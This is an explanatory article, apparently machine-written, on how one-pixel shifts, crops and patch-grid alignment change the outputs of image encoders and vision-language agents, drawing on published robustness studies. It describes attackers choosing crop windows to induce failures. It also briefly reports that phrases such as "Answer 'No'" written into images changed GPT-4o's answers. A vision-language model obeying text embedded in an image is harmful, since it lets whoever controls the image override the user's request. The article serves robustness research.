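# How small shifts and crops of an image affect vision-language agents

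## From pixels to clicks and movements

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the output fits millions of examples. Developers use VLMs to describe photographs and transcribe documents, and increasingly as the core of agents, which are systems that act repeatedly on a computer or in the physical world based on visual input. An agent on a computer receives screenshots and returns clicks and keystrokes. The robotics counterpart is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a VLM extended to output robot movements from camera images.

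An agent rarely receives exactly the same image twice. A banner pushes a web page down by forty pixels, a user zooms the browser out a little, or someone bumps the camera above a robot arm. People barely notice such changes, but a neural network can give a different answer after a shift of a single pixel. An agent may therefore fail on a task it passed in testing, and someone who controls part of the image may be able to choose a shift that makes it fail. How a shift leads to a failure depends on the steps between the image and the click or movement, several of which are ordinary image processing.

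### One screenshot, step by step

Software usually shrinks a 1920×1080 screenshot before a VLM processes it, because larger images require more computation. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a guide for developers who build on Claude models, gives the standard-tier limits as 1,568 pixels per side and 1,568 visual tokens per image. A visual token is the unit the language model receives for a piece of the image, here 28×28 pixels. The largest size with the same proportions that meets both limits is 1456×819. Shrinking the screenshot to that size involves resampling, which means computing a new pixel grid from the old one. Each new pixel spans about 1.3 old ones in each direction, so its value has to blend several of them.

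Systems differ in how they resize images. Claude's high-resolution tier accepts the same screenshot unchanged. When Claude operates a computer, the agent's own software must shrink oversized screenshots because the interface rejects them, according to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shrinks a 2048×2048 image to 1600×1600 at the "high" level of detail but leaves it unchanged at "original", the level it recommends for operating computers. Early VLMs resized images more crudely. According to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026), the first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448×448 pixels regardless of its shape, and only later versions varied the size with the image.

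Next, a fixed grid cuts the image into square patches of 14 or 16 pixels a side. The image encoder, the part of the network that handles pictures, turns each patch into a vector (a list of numbers). Through an operation called attention, it then updates each vector with a weighted mix of others, so the vector for a plain gray patch can reflect the button around it. Most VLMs also merge neighboring patches to reduce computation. In the Qwen models, a small network compresses each block of 2×2 patches into one visual token, as the Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes. By the formulas in *VTCBench* (2025), an 896×896 image becomes 1,024 visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL, which has 14-pixel patches, and 784 in Qwen3-VL, which has 16-pixel patches. Google's Gemma 3 merges more heavily. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it averages 4,096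 patches down to 256 tokens, so each token covers 56×56 pixels.

The grid starts at the top left corner of the image, and the software pads the image if it doesn't fill the last row or column of patches. Claude's 1456×819 screenshot gets 21 empty rows of pixels at the bottom, which bring its height to 840, a multiple of 28. The vector made from a patch describes the patch's content but not its position, so the network also adds numbers that depend on the patch's row and column.

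The language model then receives one sequence containing general instructions, the visual tokens, and the user's request, such as "click Submit". *What Happens Before Decoding?* (2026) divides the processing that follows into two stages. In the prefill stage, the model processes the whole sequence in a single pass. In the decoding stage, it produces the answer piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before it. Researchers call the task of finding the screen coordinates of the element that an instruction describes graphical user interface (GUI) grounding. Many models write the coordinates as ordinary text, such as "x=523, y=217".

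An agent that clicks by writing out a coordinate such as 523 has to produce a number that appears nowhere in the image. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving GUI Grounding with Explicit Position-to-Coordinate Mapping*, point out that the only record of where a button lies is the position information attached to its visual tokens, and the model has to learn from examples how to turn that into digits. They think this is why models trained at one screen size do badly at another. To address this, they added a few extra tokens to the input, each carrying the pixel coordinate of a patch, like the marks along a ruler. They tested the method on ScreenSpot-Pro, a benchmark of 1,581 tasks in professional desktop software, where a click counts as correct if it lands inside the target's box. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-VL with the extra tokens raised the share of correct clicks from 31.1 to 37.2 percent.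 The gain fits their explanation, but most of the misses must have other causes.

*How Auxiliary Reasoning Unleashes GUI Grounding in VLMs* (2025) found that some models wrote the wrong coordinates even when their attention peaked on the right element. The model in *MolmoPoint* (2026) selects one of the visual tokens and then refines the point with further tokens, instead of writing coordinates as digits.

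The coordinates a model writes refer to the image it received, so the agent's software must convert them back to the real screen. For the Claude screenshot, the factor is 1920/1456, about 1.32, so a click at (700, 400) belongs at about (923, 527). Gemini models instead write coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1000 in each direction. Google's conversion code turns x=450 and y=120 on a 1440×900 screen into the pixel (648, 108). Conversion mistakes can look like vision failures. If the code divides by the padded height of 840 instead of 819, a click near the bottom of a 1080-pixel-high screen will land about 26 pixels too high, even if the model's coordinates are correct.

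Shrinking a screenshot also leaves less room for error in clicks. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a checkbox 16 pixels wide on a 3840×2160 display, which is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280×720 screenshot. A click three pixels off center in the smaller image would miss the checkbox but still hit a large button.

After the click, the software takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, and the cycle repeats until the task ends. The next screenshot shows the result of a missed click, so the agent has a chance to correct it, unless the click did something irreversible, such as sending an email.

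A VLA shares most of this chain and differs at the end. It commonly outputs seven numbers several times a second: three for how far the gripper should move along each axis, three for how far it should turn about each axis, and one for whether it should open or close. There is no screen to scale back to. The network learns in training how pixels in the camera image relate to centimeters on the table, and what it learns suits the camera positions used in training.

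### Why it matters where a grid starts

Shrinking an image means keeping fewer values than one had, and the choice of which to keep can matter a great deal. Picture a row of eight pixels that alternate between black and white, and halve its length by keeping every second pixel:

- The row: black, white, black, white, black, white, black, white.
- Keep pixels 1, 3, 5 and 7: black, black, black, black.
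- Keep pixels 2, 4, 6 and 8: white, white, white, white.

Moving the picture by one pixel has the same effect as moving the starting point, so a shift that nobody would notice turns a black row into a white one. This distortion, called aliasing, appears when a fine pattern is sampled too coarsely, so that the result depends on where the samples fall. It also makes wagon wheels in films appear to turn backwards. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) describe the general problem in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*. A network that halves a signal can keep either the even positions or the odd ones, and both results are equally valid. Conventional networks always keep the even positions, but a one-pixel shift swaps the two results.

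The standard fix is to blur before sampling. If each pixel first becomes the average of itself and its neighbor, the striped row turns uniformly gray, and it no longer matters which pixel comes first. But blurring often fixes the problem only partly. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) uses the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 (0 for black, 1 for white) as an example. A common network operation takes the larger value of each pair, which gives 0, 1, 0, 1. After a shift by one pixel, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. With a blur inserted, the two results become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer but still different. Blurring also removes detail, and much of the detail in a screenshot is text.

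Cutting an image into patches discards no pixels but has a similar weakness. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) note that the patch step is equivalent to sliding a filter over the image and keeping the result only at widely spaced positions, one per patch. When the image shifts by a pixel, every patch contains a slightly different set of pixels. This may move a thin line between two table cells from the last pixel column of one patch to the first pixel column of the next.

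It is less clear how much the resampling step matters for clicking. Anthropic found in internal tests that several common resizing algorithms gave identical results, although it gives no figures. This is mildly reassuring about software that resizes images properly, but ordinary resizing algorithms already include some blurring. The reassurance does not extend to images designed to exploit a particular algorithm.

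### What should stay and what should move

Write x for an image, shift(x, d) for the same image moved by d pixels, and f for whatever the model computes. Shift invariance means that the output stays the same when the input moves:

f(shift(x, d)) = f(x)

Shift equivariance means that the output moves by the same amount as the input:

f(shift(x, d)) = shift(f(x), d)

For a model whose output is a click position, the second formula becomes click(shift(x, d)) = click(x) + d. If the Submit button moves 40 pixels down, the click should move 40 pixels down.

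Answering "What is this?" calls for invariance, because a cat remains a cat anywhere in the photograph. Clicking and grasping call for equivariance, because the click or grip has to move when the button or cup does. An agent needs both at once, since it has to recognize a button wherever it appears and also track its location. An encoder that discarded all location information would be perfectly invariant, but an agent could not use it to locate a button to click.

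An agent doesn't need exact equivariance, because a click anywhere inside the button works. A real system couldn't achieve it anyway. For example, Gemini writes coordinates as whole numbers on a scale of 1000, but a button that moves 10 pixels on a 1440-pixel-wide screen moves 6.94 units on that scale.

A patch grid has what Zhang calls periodic equivariance, meaning that the formula holds for shifts that are multiples of a certain number N and may fail for shifts in between. With 14-pixel patches, moving an image by exactly 14 pixels produces the same patches one cell further along, apart from the edges. If the model then merges 2×2 groups of patches, a 14-pixel shift changes which patches are grouped together, and the same visual tokens recur only after a shift of 28 pixels. Even then, the tokens carry new position information. Ding and colleagues found that in the standard vision transformer,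 the type of image encoder that most VLMs use, the patch step and the usual position codes break equivariance, while attention over the whole image and the layers that process each vector separately preserve it.

### Two ways to move an image

Shifting an image leaves a gap on one side. A cyclic shift fills it with the pixels pushed off the opposite edge. Nothing enters or leaves the image, so any change in the output must come from how the network is built. Zhang used cyclic shifts in some of his experiments for this reason.

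When a camera turns by a small angle, part of the scene leaves the field of view on one side and a new part enters on the other. *Lost in Translation* (Shifman and Weiss, 2024) imitates this with a crop shift, which cuts a slightly different window out of a larger image. The larger image is 256×256 pixels and the window is 224×224. Moving the window one pixel to the right drops the leftmost column and adds a new one on the right, which replaces 224 of 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent.

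Chaman and Dokmanić explain that even a small difference near the border may matter because each layer of the network amplifies it and spreads it inward, until invariance fails even in a network that does no downsampling. A design that passes every cyclic-shift test may therefore still fail when a real camera turns. Realistic shifts in screenshots are usually crop shifts too, since scrolling down a page removes a strip at the top and reveals another at the bottom. If the browser's toolbar stays in place, only part of the image moves, which neither the cyclic nor the crop definition covers exactly.

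### Where a small shift gets in

Suppose a web page scrolls up by 10 pixels on the 1920×1080 display from before, and the software shrinks the screenshot to 1456×819 for Claude. The scroll can affect the outcome at five points in the chain.

1. Resampling. Ten screen pixels become about 7.6 pixels in the smaller image. Because this is not a whole number, the new image is not simply a moved copy of the old one: thin lines and letters blend differently with their surroundings.

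2. Patch-grid phase, the offset between the image content and the fixed grid that cuts it into patches. Ercan (2026), in *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers*, writes it as a pair of numbers, each running from 0 to one less than the patch size, which makes 196 possible phases for 14-pixel patches. Ercan expects the phase to matter most near the boundaries of objects, where neighboring pixels belong to different things.

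3. Position information. Every element on the page has moved toward the top and may now fall in another row of the grid, with another position code.

4. Content at the edges. A strip of the page has gone and another has arrived. The newcomer might be a second button that resembles the target.

5. The coordinate output. The model must write a new number, and a model that writes digits one at a time can go badly wrong on a small change. If the right answer moves from 402 to 394, the first digit has to change, and a model that keeps the 4 lands far from the target.

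Experimenters can separate some of these by choosing the shift carefully. A cyclic shift preserves the content, and sending the image at its original size avoids resampling. A shift by exactly one visual token keeps the phase and changes only the position code and the edges. Keeping the phase is hard in the example above, because 28 pixels in the shrunken image correspond to 36.9 pixels on the screen. Only shifts by multiples of 480 screen pixels reproduce the same cut exactly, so scrolling on a real display nearly always changes the phase.

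### Counting the failures

Three measures recur in this field, and they can give very different results. Suppose an agent attempts five clicks, then repeats them with the content moved 4 pixels and then 8 pixels to the right. The correct target area moves with the content.

| Invented results | Not shifted | Shifted 4 pixels | Shifted 8 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click A | right | right | right |
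| Click B | right | wrong | right |
| Click C | right | right | wrong |
| Click D | wrong | right | right |
| Click E | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The net accuracy change is the average accuracy after the alteration minus the average accuracy before it. In the invented table it is zero for both shifts. The flip rate is the share of items whose result changes between right and wrong. For the 4-pixel shift, clicks B and D flip, so the flip rate is 40 percent. If b of n items go from right to wrong and c go from wrong to right, the flip rate is (b + c)/n and the net accuracy change is (c − b)/n, so flips in opposite directions cancel only in the net change. Worst-case accuracy is the share of items answered correctly under every shift or crop in an allowed set. Only click A is correct at all three positions, so worst-case accuracy is 20 percent.

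*GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) reduced the font size on web pages by up to a fifth and tested UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model trained to operate screens, on 390 matched pairs of screenshots in each of four conditions. Over the 1,560 pairs, 79 clicks went from right to wrong and 85 from wrong to right. More than one click in ten changed its result, but average accuracy rose by only about 0.4 percentage points, so the average alone would suggest that font size makes no difference to this model.

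Studies of image classifiers often use related measures that don't account for correctness. Shifman and Weiss define consistency as the probability that a random shift from the allowed set leaves the output unchanged, and adversarial robustness as the share of images for which no shift in the set changes the output. A classifier that gives every image the same label scores 100 percent on both. Worst-case accuracy avoids this problem because it counts only correct outputs.

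Which measure to use depends on whether the shift is accidental or chosen by an attacker. The flip rate and the average are mostly sufficient for accidental shifts, such as when a user scrolls or a camera sags. Worst-case accuracy is the relevant measure when an attacker can try many positions and keep the one that works. It cannot rise as more shifts are allowed, so a worst-case result over three positions is not comparable to one over all 196 phases of a patch.

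Flip rates also need a control, because many VLMs choose their words partly at random and can give different results for the same image. If 8 percent of results flip when the unshifted image is sent again, a 10 percent flip rate after a shift is little evidence that the shift had an effect.

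## One-pixel shifts in image classifiers and encoders

Small image shifts can disrupt convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which dominated computer vision in the 2010s, despite two safeguards that for years seemed to solve the problem. The first is that a CNN slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each filter matches at every position, so when the image moves, the record moves with it. In the 1980s Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed an early CNN, wrote that moving a pattern does not affect the response of the last layer at all. Developers later added the second safeguard by training on randomly placed crops of every photograph. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) examines why neither safeguard worked.

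Image classifiers' sensitivity to shifts was first found through deliberate attacks. *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran et al., 2017) credits Fawzi and Frossard with showing in 2015 that shifts and rotations could fool classifiers of handwritten digits and tiny photographs. The paper extended the attack to ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using shifts of up to 24 pixels on images 299 pixels wide and rotations of up to 30 degrees. ResNet-50, a common CNN, labeled 76.0 percent of the unaltered images correctly and 73.2 percent after random shifts alone. When the attack tried a grid of shifts on each image and kept the worst one, accuracy fell to 60.4 percent. Adding rotations to the grid lowered it to 31.4 percent.

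Shifting a photograph pushes a strip of it out of the frame, but this lost content can't be the main cause of the fall in accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues trained another network on images with a wide black border, so that nothing left the frame when the picture moved. The worst shift then cut accuracy from 73.6 to 28.0 percent, a much larger fall than before.

Azulay and Weiss tested one-pixel shifts without searching for ones that would change the label. They gave six CNNs 1,000 ImageNet photographs each and compared the top label before and after the shift. In the first test, they cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to the network's input size and then moved the square diagonally by one pixel. In the second, they shrank the photograph to about 100 pixels, placed it on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. For the three architectures whose figures they list, the label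 changed on 5 to 14 percent of images in the first test and 11 to 29 percent in the second. Two ResNet-50 networks from different software libraries changed their labels on 6 and 14 percent of the crops, so details of training matter a good deal. The crop figures are the better guide to ordinary photographs because the black canvas is unlike anything in the training data.

### Why sliding filters lose the property

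A CNN's filters are equivariant, but downsampling makes the network sensitive to shifts by causing the same aliasing in its maps as in the striped row of pixels. If a filter responds only when the tip of a dog's ear lies exactly at its center, a one-pixel shift can move that response to a position that the network drops. This also changes the average over the map, which many CNNs use as their final summary of the image.

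Repeated shrinking makes this worse because the factors multiply. In InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss tested, the total factor is 60 in each direction. Exact invariance then holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels both across and down, which is one in 3,600 possible shifts. Simoncelli and colleagues had warned in 1992 not to expect literal translation invariance from a system that combines convolution with subsampling.

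Azulay and Weiss found two further pieces of evidence for this explanation. They trained classifiers on the networks' intermediate layers and found that shifting the input by one pixel changed the label less than 5 percent of the time on early layers and more often on deeper ones. They also trained a CNN without downsampling on small photographs. It was perfectly invariant to shifts and about as accurate as the ordinary version, but the design requires too much computation for large images.

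Blurring would be a complete remedy in a system that only adds and multiplies by constants. Neural networks also contain nonlinear steps, such as setting all values below a threshold to zero, and these can bring the problem back. Azulay and Weiss give a small example:

| Step | Pattern | Same pattern, one place to the left |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| After blurring | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 |
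| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 1 6 1 0 |
| Values below 5 become zero | 0 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 0 |

After the third step both rows still add up to 8, so the shift would not change an average over the map. After the last step the sums are 0 and 6. Whether this happens in a real network depends on the thresholds it learned in training.

### Why training does not repair it

A network could still learn to ignore shifts, since random cropping shows it each training photograph at many offsets. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns this only for pictures that resemble the training photographs, and people take photographs in predictable ways. When they marked the eyes of the Tibetan terriers in ImageNet by hand, they found that nearly every picture was a centered close-up of the dog's face. A network can fit such data perfectly and still be sensitive to shifts when the terrier is small and in the corner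 of a room.

Two of their experiments support this. When they placed photographs on the black canvas at close to the size used in training, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for photographs shrunk to 100 pixels. They also scored how typical each test photograph was by its similarity to its ten nearest training images. The rate of label changes was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30 percent for the least typical, even though both groups were cropped the same way.

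Engstrom and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on images randomly shifted and rotated within the same range as the attack. Its accuracy against the worst combination of shift and rotation rose only from 31.4 to 32.9 percent, and its accuracy against the worst shift alone fell from 60.4 to 45.7 percent.

### When the answer is a location

An object detector draws a box around each object as well as labeling it, so it is more similar than a classifier to an agent that has to click on a button. In *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, Manfredi and Wang (2020) tested three detectors on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. They placed each photograph on a black canvas at four positions, at most one pixel apart in each direction, and scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the real objects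 and reports fewer false ones. A box counted as correct if it overlapped sufficiently with the true box, so it had to move with the object.

For each photograph, they then looked for the positions that raised and lowered the overall score most. The score depends on a ranking of the detections from all photographs together, so an exact search would have required checking about 2^10,000 combinations of positions. They instead adjusted one photograph at a time, an approximation that can only understate the true range.

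RetinaNet scored 56.7 without shifts and from 53.9 to 59.0 with them, depending on the positions chosen. Faster R-CNN scored 59.0, with a range of 55.7 to 62.1, and CenterNet scored 53.0, with a range of 49.2 to 57.3. The unshifted scores of RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN are 2.3 points apart, so shifting each photograph by one pixel can reverse their order. With shifts of up to 15 pixels, on a sample of 100 photographs, RetinaNet ranged from 53.6 to 75.1.

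Manfredi and Wang also tested whether photographers' habits explain the sensitivity by retraining the detectors on aerial images, which have no preferred center or upright direction. The gap between best and worst scores barely narrowed for RetinaNet (from 5.1 to 4.8 points) and Faster R-CNN (from 6.4 to 5.8), and narrowed more for CenterNet (from 8.1 to 5.8). They concluded that photographers' bias is not a major factor in detection. The result suggests that unbiased framing would leave most of the sensitivity in place, but it doesn't refute Azulay and Weiss, because COCO photographs already contain objects all over the frame, whereas ImageNet pictures tend to center on one.

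### One pixel of camera movement

By 2024 most leading encoders were vision transformers trained on far larger collections of images than earlier encoders. Some researchers expected scale alone to make them robust. Shifman and Weiss tested this with crop shifts as small as one pixel, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which no possible crop cuts off the main object. Two of the encoders they tested were trained at large scale. OpenCLIP, an open version of OpenAI's CLIP, learned to match two billion images with their captions, and DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels.

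Checking whether the predicted label changes is a crude way to detect changes in an encoder, because another program may use the same encoder for something other than classification. The encoder's output is a vector of 512 to 2,048 numbers, and any shift changes it a little. To decide when the change matters, Shifman and Weiss used the vector as a search query. They found the most similar picture among about 1,300 others of the same class, shifted the test image and searched again. If the search returned a different picture, they counted the representation as changed.

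| Images affected by a one-pixel crop shift | Nearest picture changes, random shift | Nearest picture changes, worst shift | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vision transformer | 29.0% | 62.8% | not given | not given |
| ResNet-50 | 24.0% | 53.7% | 5.5% | 13.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L (a modern CNN) | 13.7% | 34.4% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 18.0% | 43.0% | 5.6% | 14.6% |
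| DINOv2 | 15.2% | 37.6% | 2.4% | 6.6% |

Shifman and Weiss say in their summary that a one-pixel translation can significantly change the representation of about 40 percent of images in state-of-the-art models. That figure is for the worst of the possible one-pixel shifts; for an arbitrary one, the rate for the same two encoders is 15 to 18 percent. Larger-scale training did not guarantee stability, since ConvNeXt-L, trained only on ImageNet, was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on every measure in the table. Even a CNN designed to withstand cyclic shifts returned a different picture for about a tenth of the images under the worst crop shift.

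The nearest-picture test is strict because, among 1,300 pictures of the same kind of object, several may be almost equally similar to the test image, and a tiny change in the vector can then change which one ranks first. For a photograph of a baby with a lens cap, DINOv2's nearest neighbor alternated among four pictures as the window moved, and all four resembled the original. The result also depends on the images. The worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbor for 38 percent of images on ImageNet and 25 percent on Places365, a collection of scene photographs.

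Ercan defines a more direct measure for work on patch-grid phase. One computes the encoder's features for the same image point at several phases, aligns them, and averages their squared distances from the mean. Unlike a change of neighbor, this average shows how far the features moved.

The label columns are easier to interpret, and their values grow with shift distance. Under the worst shift of up to nine pixels, the label changed for 16 percent of images with DINOv2 and 35 percent with OpenCLIP. The two figures are only loosely comparable because Shifman and Weiss used a trained classifier on top of DINOv2 and a vote among similar training images for OpenCLIP. In several of their examples, DINOv2's probability for the correct label rises and falls in regular waves as the window slides. They attribute the waves to the encoder's non-overlapping patches, which is consistent with an effect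 of patch-grid phase.

### An attacker who only chooses the window

In the worst-shift columns, an attacker chooses which part of a larger image the model receives but changes no pixel values. A 224-pixel window fits into a 256-pixel image at 33 positions across and 33 down, or 1,089 in total. If the window can move by at most s pixels in each direction, there are (2s + 1)² positions, which gives 9 for s = 1 and 361 for s = 9.

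An attacker can find a damaging shift by trying several at random. Engstrom and colleagues compared this with the usual attack on neural networks, which uses the network's internal calculations to find the most damaging direction of change. On ImageNet, 200 steps of the usual attack reduced accuracy to 63.1 percent, while picking the worst of ten random shifts and rotations reduced it to 47.8 percent. The damage varies so irregularly with the shift that the usual attack tends to stop at a shift that is worse than its neighbors but not the worst overall. Random trials also need only the model's answers, so they work on a model behind a commercial interface.

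Random crops succeed much less often than this search, but the gap is smaller than independent failures would produce. If each window had the same independent chance p of changing the result, an attacker choosing among k windows would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For OpenCLIP's nearest picture, p is 0.18, so choosing among the eight neighboring windows would succeed about 80 percent of the time. The measured rate is 43 percent, so failures must cluster, with the result changing for shifts in several directions on some images and in none on others.

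Some published figures fall between the two measures. *Zero-Shot Visual Classification with Guided Cropping* (2023) ran CLIP on ten random crops of each image, 90 to 100 percent of the original width, and only about 60 percent of the images kept the same label in all ten. The crops were random, but requiring all ten to agree makes the test a small worst-case search. The crops also varied in size, so the test mixes shifts with changes of scale.

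People may show part of this effect too. Srivastava, Ben-Yosef and Boix (2019), in *Minimal Images in Deep Neural Networks*, built on earlier work showing that people abruptly stop recognizing an object when a very small crop moves or shrinks slightly. They found the same sharp drops in neural networks, but much more pronounced. Often a network classified one crop correctly and failed on another that differed by a single row or column of pixels, even when the crops were larger than the smallest ones people can recognize. A worst-case search over tight crops therefore partly measures how much visual evidence the crop leaves, so it matters that Shifman and Weiss kept the object in view.

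*Alias-Free ViT* (Michaeli and Soudry, 2025) tested four types of transformer-based ImageNet classifier on every crop shift of up to six pixels. The plain vision transformer, the design closest to the encoders in most VLMs, lost the most accuracy. For shifts of a fraction of a pixel, however, it did better than the designs that include convolutions. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) tested SigLIP, an encoder that many VLMs use, and the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, but it rotated the images instead of cropping them. Both encoders' features were more stable than DINOv2's. Rotation moves every pixel by a different amount, so this ranking may not hold for a one-pixel crop.

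### From a changed vector to a changed answer

An agent doesn't search for the nearest picture, and its language model may have learned in training to ignore the variation that the search test detects. *What DINO saw* (2026) offers some evidence that a later stage can do this. It trains a simple classifier on DINOv2's features to label each region of a photograph, then shifts the photographs cyclically and moves the features back into place before classifying them. The overlap between predicted and true regions fell only from 0.762 to 0.760. The paper attributes this to the classifier learning to ignore position effects when it has enough training data, and predicts problems where there is little or none. An average like this can also hide changes in individual regions, if some labels become correct while others become wrong.

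Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, tested complete VLMs by shifting images cyclically 4 to 16 pixels left or right and asking the same questions again. They switched off random word choice to make the answers repeatable. On NaturalBench, a set of short questions about photographs, a single shift changed 4 to 8 percent of the answers of five open models. For 11 to 24 percent of images, at least one of the shifts tried changed an answer. Padding or cropping the edges by similar amounts gave nearly the same figures. On a smaller sample of 560, GPT-4o changed 8 percent of its answers and Gemini 2.0 Flash 7 percent, with 19 and 17 percent of images affected. Both models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

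These rates are well below the 38 to 43 percent of images whose nearest neighbor changed in Shifman and Weiss's test, although the VLMs faced larger shifts. The comparison is rough because the images, models and kinds of shift all differ, but like the label columns, it suggests that much of the change in an encoder's output does not affect the answer.

The effect of a shift also depends on the kind of question. On a second benchmark, Rosenfeld and colleagues found that shifts affected 14 percent of images for questions about the overall scene and 31 percent for questions that involved counting objects or reading text, and screen agents read a lot of text.

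Many of the affected answers were unreliable to begin with. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79 percent of the NaturalBench questions correctly. Its answers to 71 percent of the questions stayed stable under all the visual changes in the study, and 88 percent of those were correct, so it got only about 56 percent of the unstable ones right. That is not much better than guessing, since each question has two options. Still, an answer can change abruptly. When asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, the same model switched from "yes" to "no" after a shift of two pixels, and its probability for the answer swung widely instead of staying near one half.

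These studies did not test where an agent clicks. An agent that describes a page correctly after a shift may still click in the wrong place, and the detector results show that predicted locations can become less accurate even when most labels do not change. An attacker who can edit the image can do more by adding text than by shifting it. Rosenfeld and colleagues wrote short phrases such as "Answer 'No'" across the images, and for 92 percent of the images, at least one phrase changed GPT-4o's answer.

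## Counting squares that line up with the patch grid

Shifting a photograph changes its alignment with the patch grid, its position codes and the content at its edges all at once, so shift tests give only indirect evidence about the patch grid. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, came closer to isolating the patch grid's effect with a much simpler task. They drew a six-by-six grid of solid-colored cells, with no lines between them, and asked VLMs for the size of the grid. They repeated this for about 40 cell sizes, with 1,200 images for each.

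Each cell had one of eight colors, chosen at random. With many more colors, a model could find the answer by counting the distinct colors in one row, and with fewer, the models guessed at every cell size. Hu and colleagues therefore chose eight so that any effect of the patch grid would be visible. Their test is good evidence that the effect exists, but not of how often it occurs in ordinary images.

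### Where the edges fall

If a model uses 14-pixel patches and the cells are 28 pixels wide, the grid is 168 pixels wide, or exactly 12 patches. The edges between the columns of cells, at pixels 28, 56, 84, 112 and 140, all fall on borders between patches. Each of the 144 patches lies inside a single cell and contains a single color.

With 33-pixel cells, the edges lie at pixels 33, 66, 99, 132 and 165. None of these is a multiple of 14, so every edge cuts through patches. The patch that covers pixels 28 to 41, for example, has 5 columns of one color and 9 of the next. The same happens vertically, and 115 of the 196 whole patches in the image contain at least one cell edge.

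Hu and colleagues argue that where the cell edges fall relative to the patches decides whether the model can count the cells. The network computes each patch's first vector from that patch alone, so the vector can record an edge that runs through the patch, but the vector for a patch of one color records only the color. To count cells, a model has to find the edges between them, and in the 28-pixel grid no patch contains one. They write that the patch step erases the edges, which is slightly overstated because a red patch next to a blue one still implies an edge, and the later attention layers could in principle compare the two.

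If the explanation is right, accuracy should drop whenever the cell size is a multiple of the patch size and recover in between. It did so in five models:

| Model | Cell sizes with a drop (pixels) | Patch size this implies | Area of one visual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 and Claude 4.5 | 28, 42, 56, 70, 84 | 14 | 28×28 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 32, 48, 64, 80 | 16 | 32×32 |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 48, 64, 80 | 16 | 32×32 |
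| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | about 42, 56, 70, 84, 98 | 14 | 28×28 |

The test gave the correct patch size for both Qwen models, whose patch sizes are public. The pattern is least clear for Qwen2.5-VL, which did badly over wide ranges of cell sizes. With GPT-4.1-mini, the drops also appeared for 5×5 and 7×7 grids.

The last two columns differ by a factor of two, which fits models that merge 2×2 patches into one token. The drops in accuracy match the smaller number. When the cells are 48 pixels wide, every other edge runs through the middle of a 32-pixel Qwen3-VL token, yet accuracy still fell. Merging the patches on either side of an edge evidently doesn't make the edge easy to count.

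Hu and colleagues varied the size of the cells but not the position of the grid. A cleaner test of their explanation would be to move an aligned grid a few pixels right and down, which would put every edge inside a patch without changing the cells. If their explanation is right, accuracy should recover. The test would also show whether adding a thin margin around the image is enough to fix the problem.

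### Why GPT-4o looked immune

GPT-4o's accuracy showed no regular drops at first. Hu and colleagues suspected that it resizes every image to one fixed size, which would hide the pattern. If that size were 512×512, each of the six cells across the image would be 512/6, or about 85.3, pixels wide after resizing, whether it started at 28 pixels or 33. Changing the original cell size would therefore not change how the cells line up with the patches.

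To get around this, they placed the grid in the top left corner of a larger black canvas. Resizing then scales the whole canvas, and the cells keep their proportion to it. If the canvas is L pixels wide, the fixed size is S and the patch size is P, a cell of D pixels becomes D × S/L pixels wide. It lines up with the patches when D is a multiple of

T = P × L / S

On a 448-pixel canvas, drops appeared at 28, 42, 56 and 70 pixels, so the period T is 14 pixels and S/P is 448/14 = 32. The formula then predicts periods of 15, 16 and 17 pixels for canvases of 480, 512 and 544 pixels, and the drops appeared at those intervals.

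The ratio alone doesn't determine S, because 448 with 14-pixel patches fits as well as 512 with 16-pixel patches. Hu and colleagues chose 512 by resizing the images to each candidate size themselves and checking which version gave the same answers as the original. They also ran the padding test on InternVL 3.5, an open model that resizes images to 448 pixels. It too showed no pattern without padding, a 14-pixel period on a 448-pixel canvas, and a 16-pixel period on a 512-pixel canvas.

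Accuracy curves are noisy, so a pattern that seems periodic may be chance. To test for this, the team compared the average accuracy at multiples of a candidate period with the average at all other cell sizes. They then shuffled the accuracies among the cell sizes many times and counted how often the shuffled data had a gap at least as large. For GPT-4.1-mini, a period of 16 had a p-value of 0.0001, or about one shuffle in 10,000. The next best candidate was 8, at 0.01, and half of its multiples are also multiples of 16.

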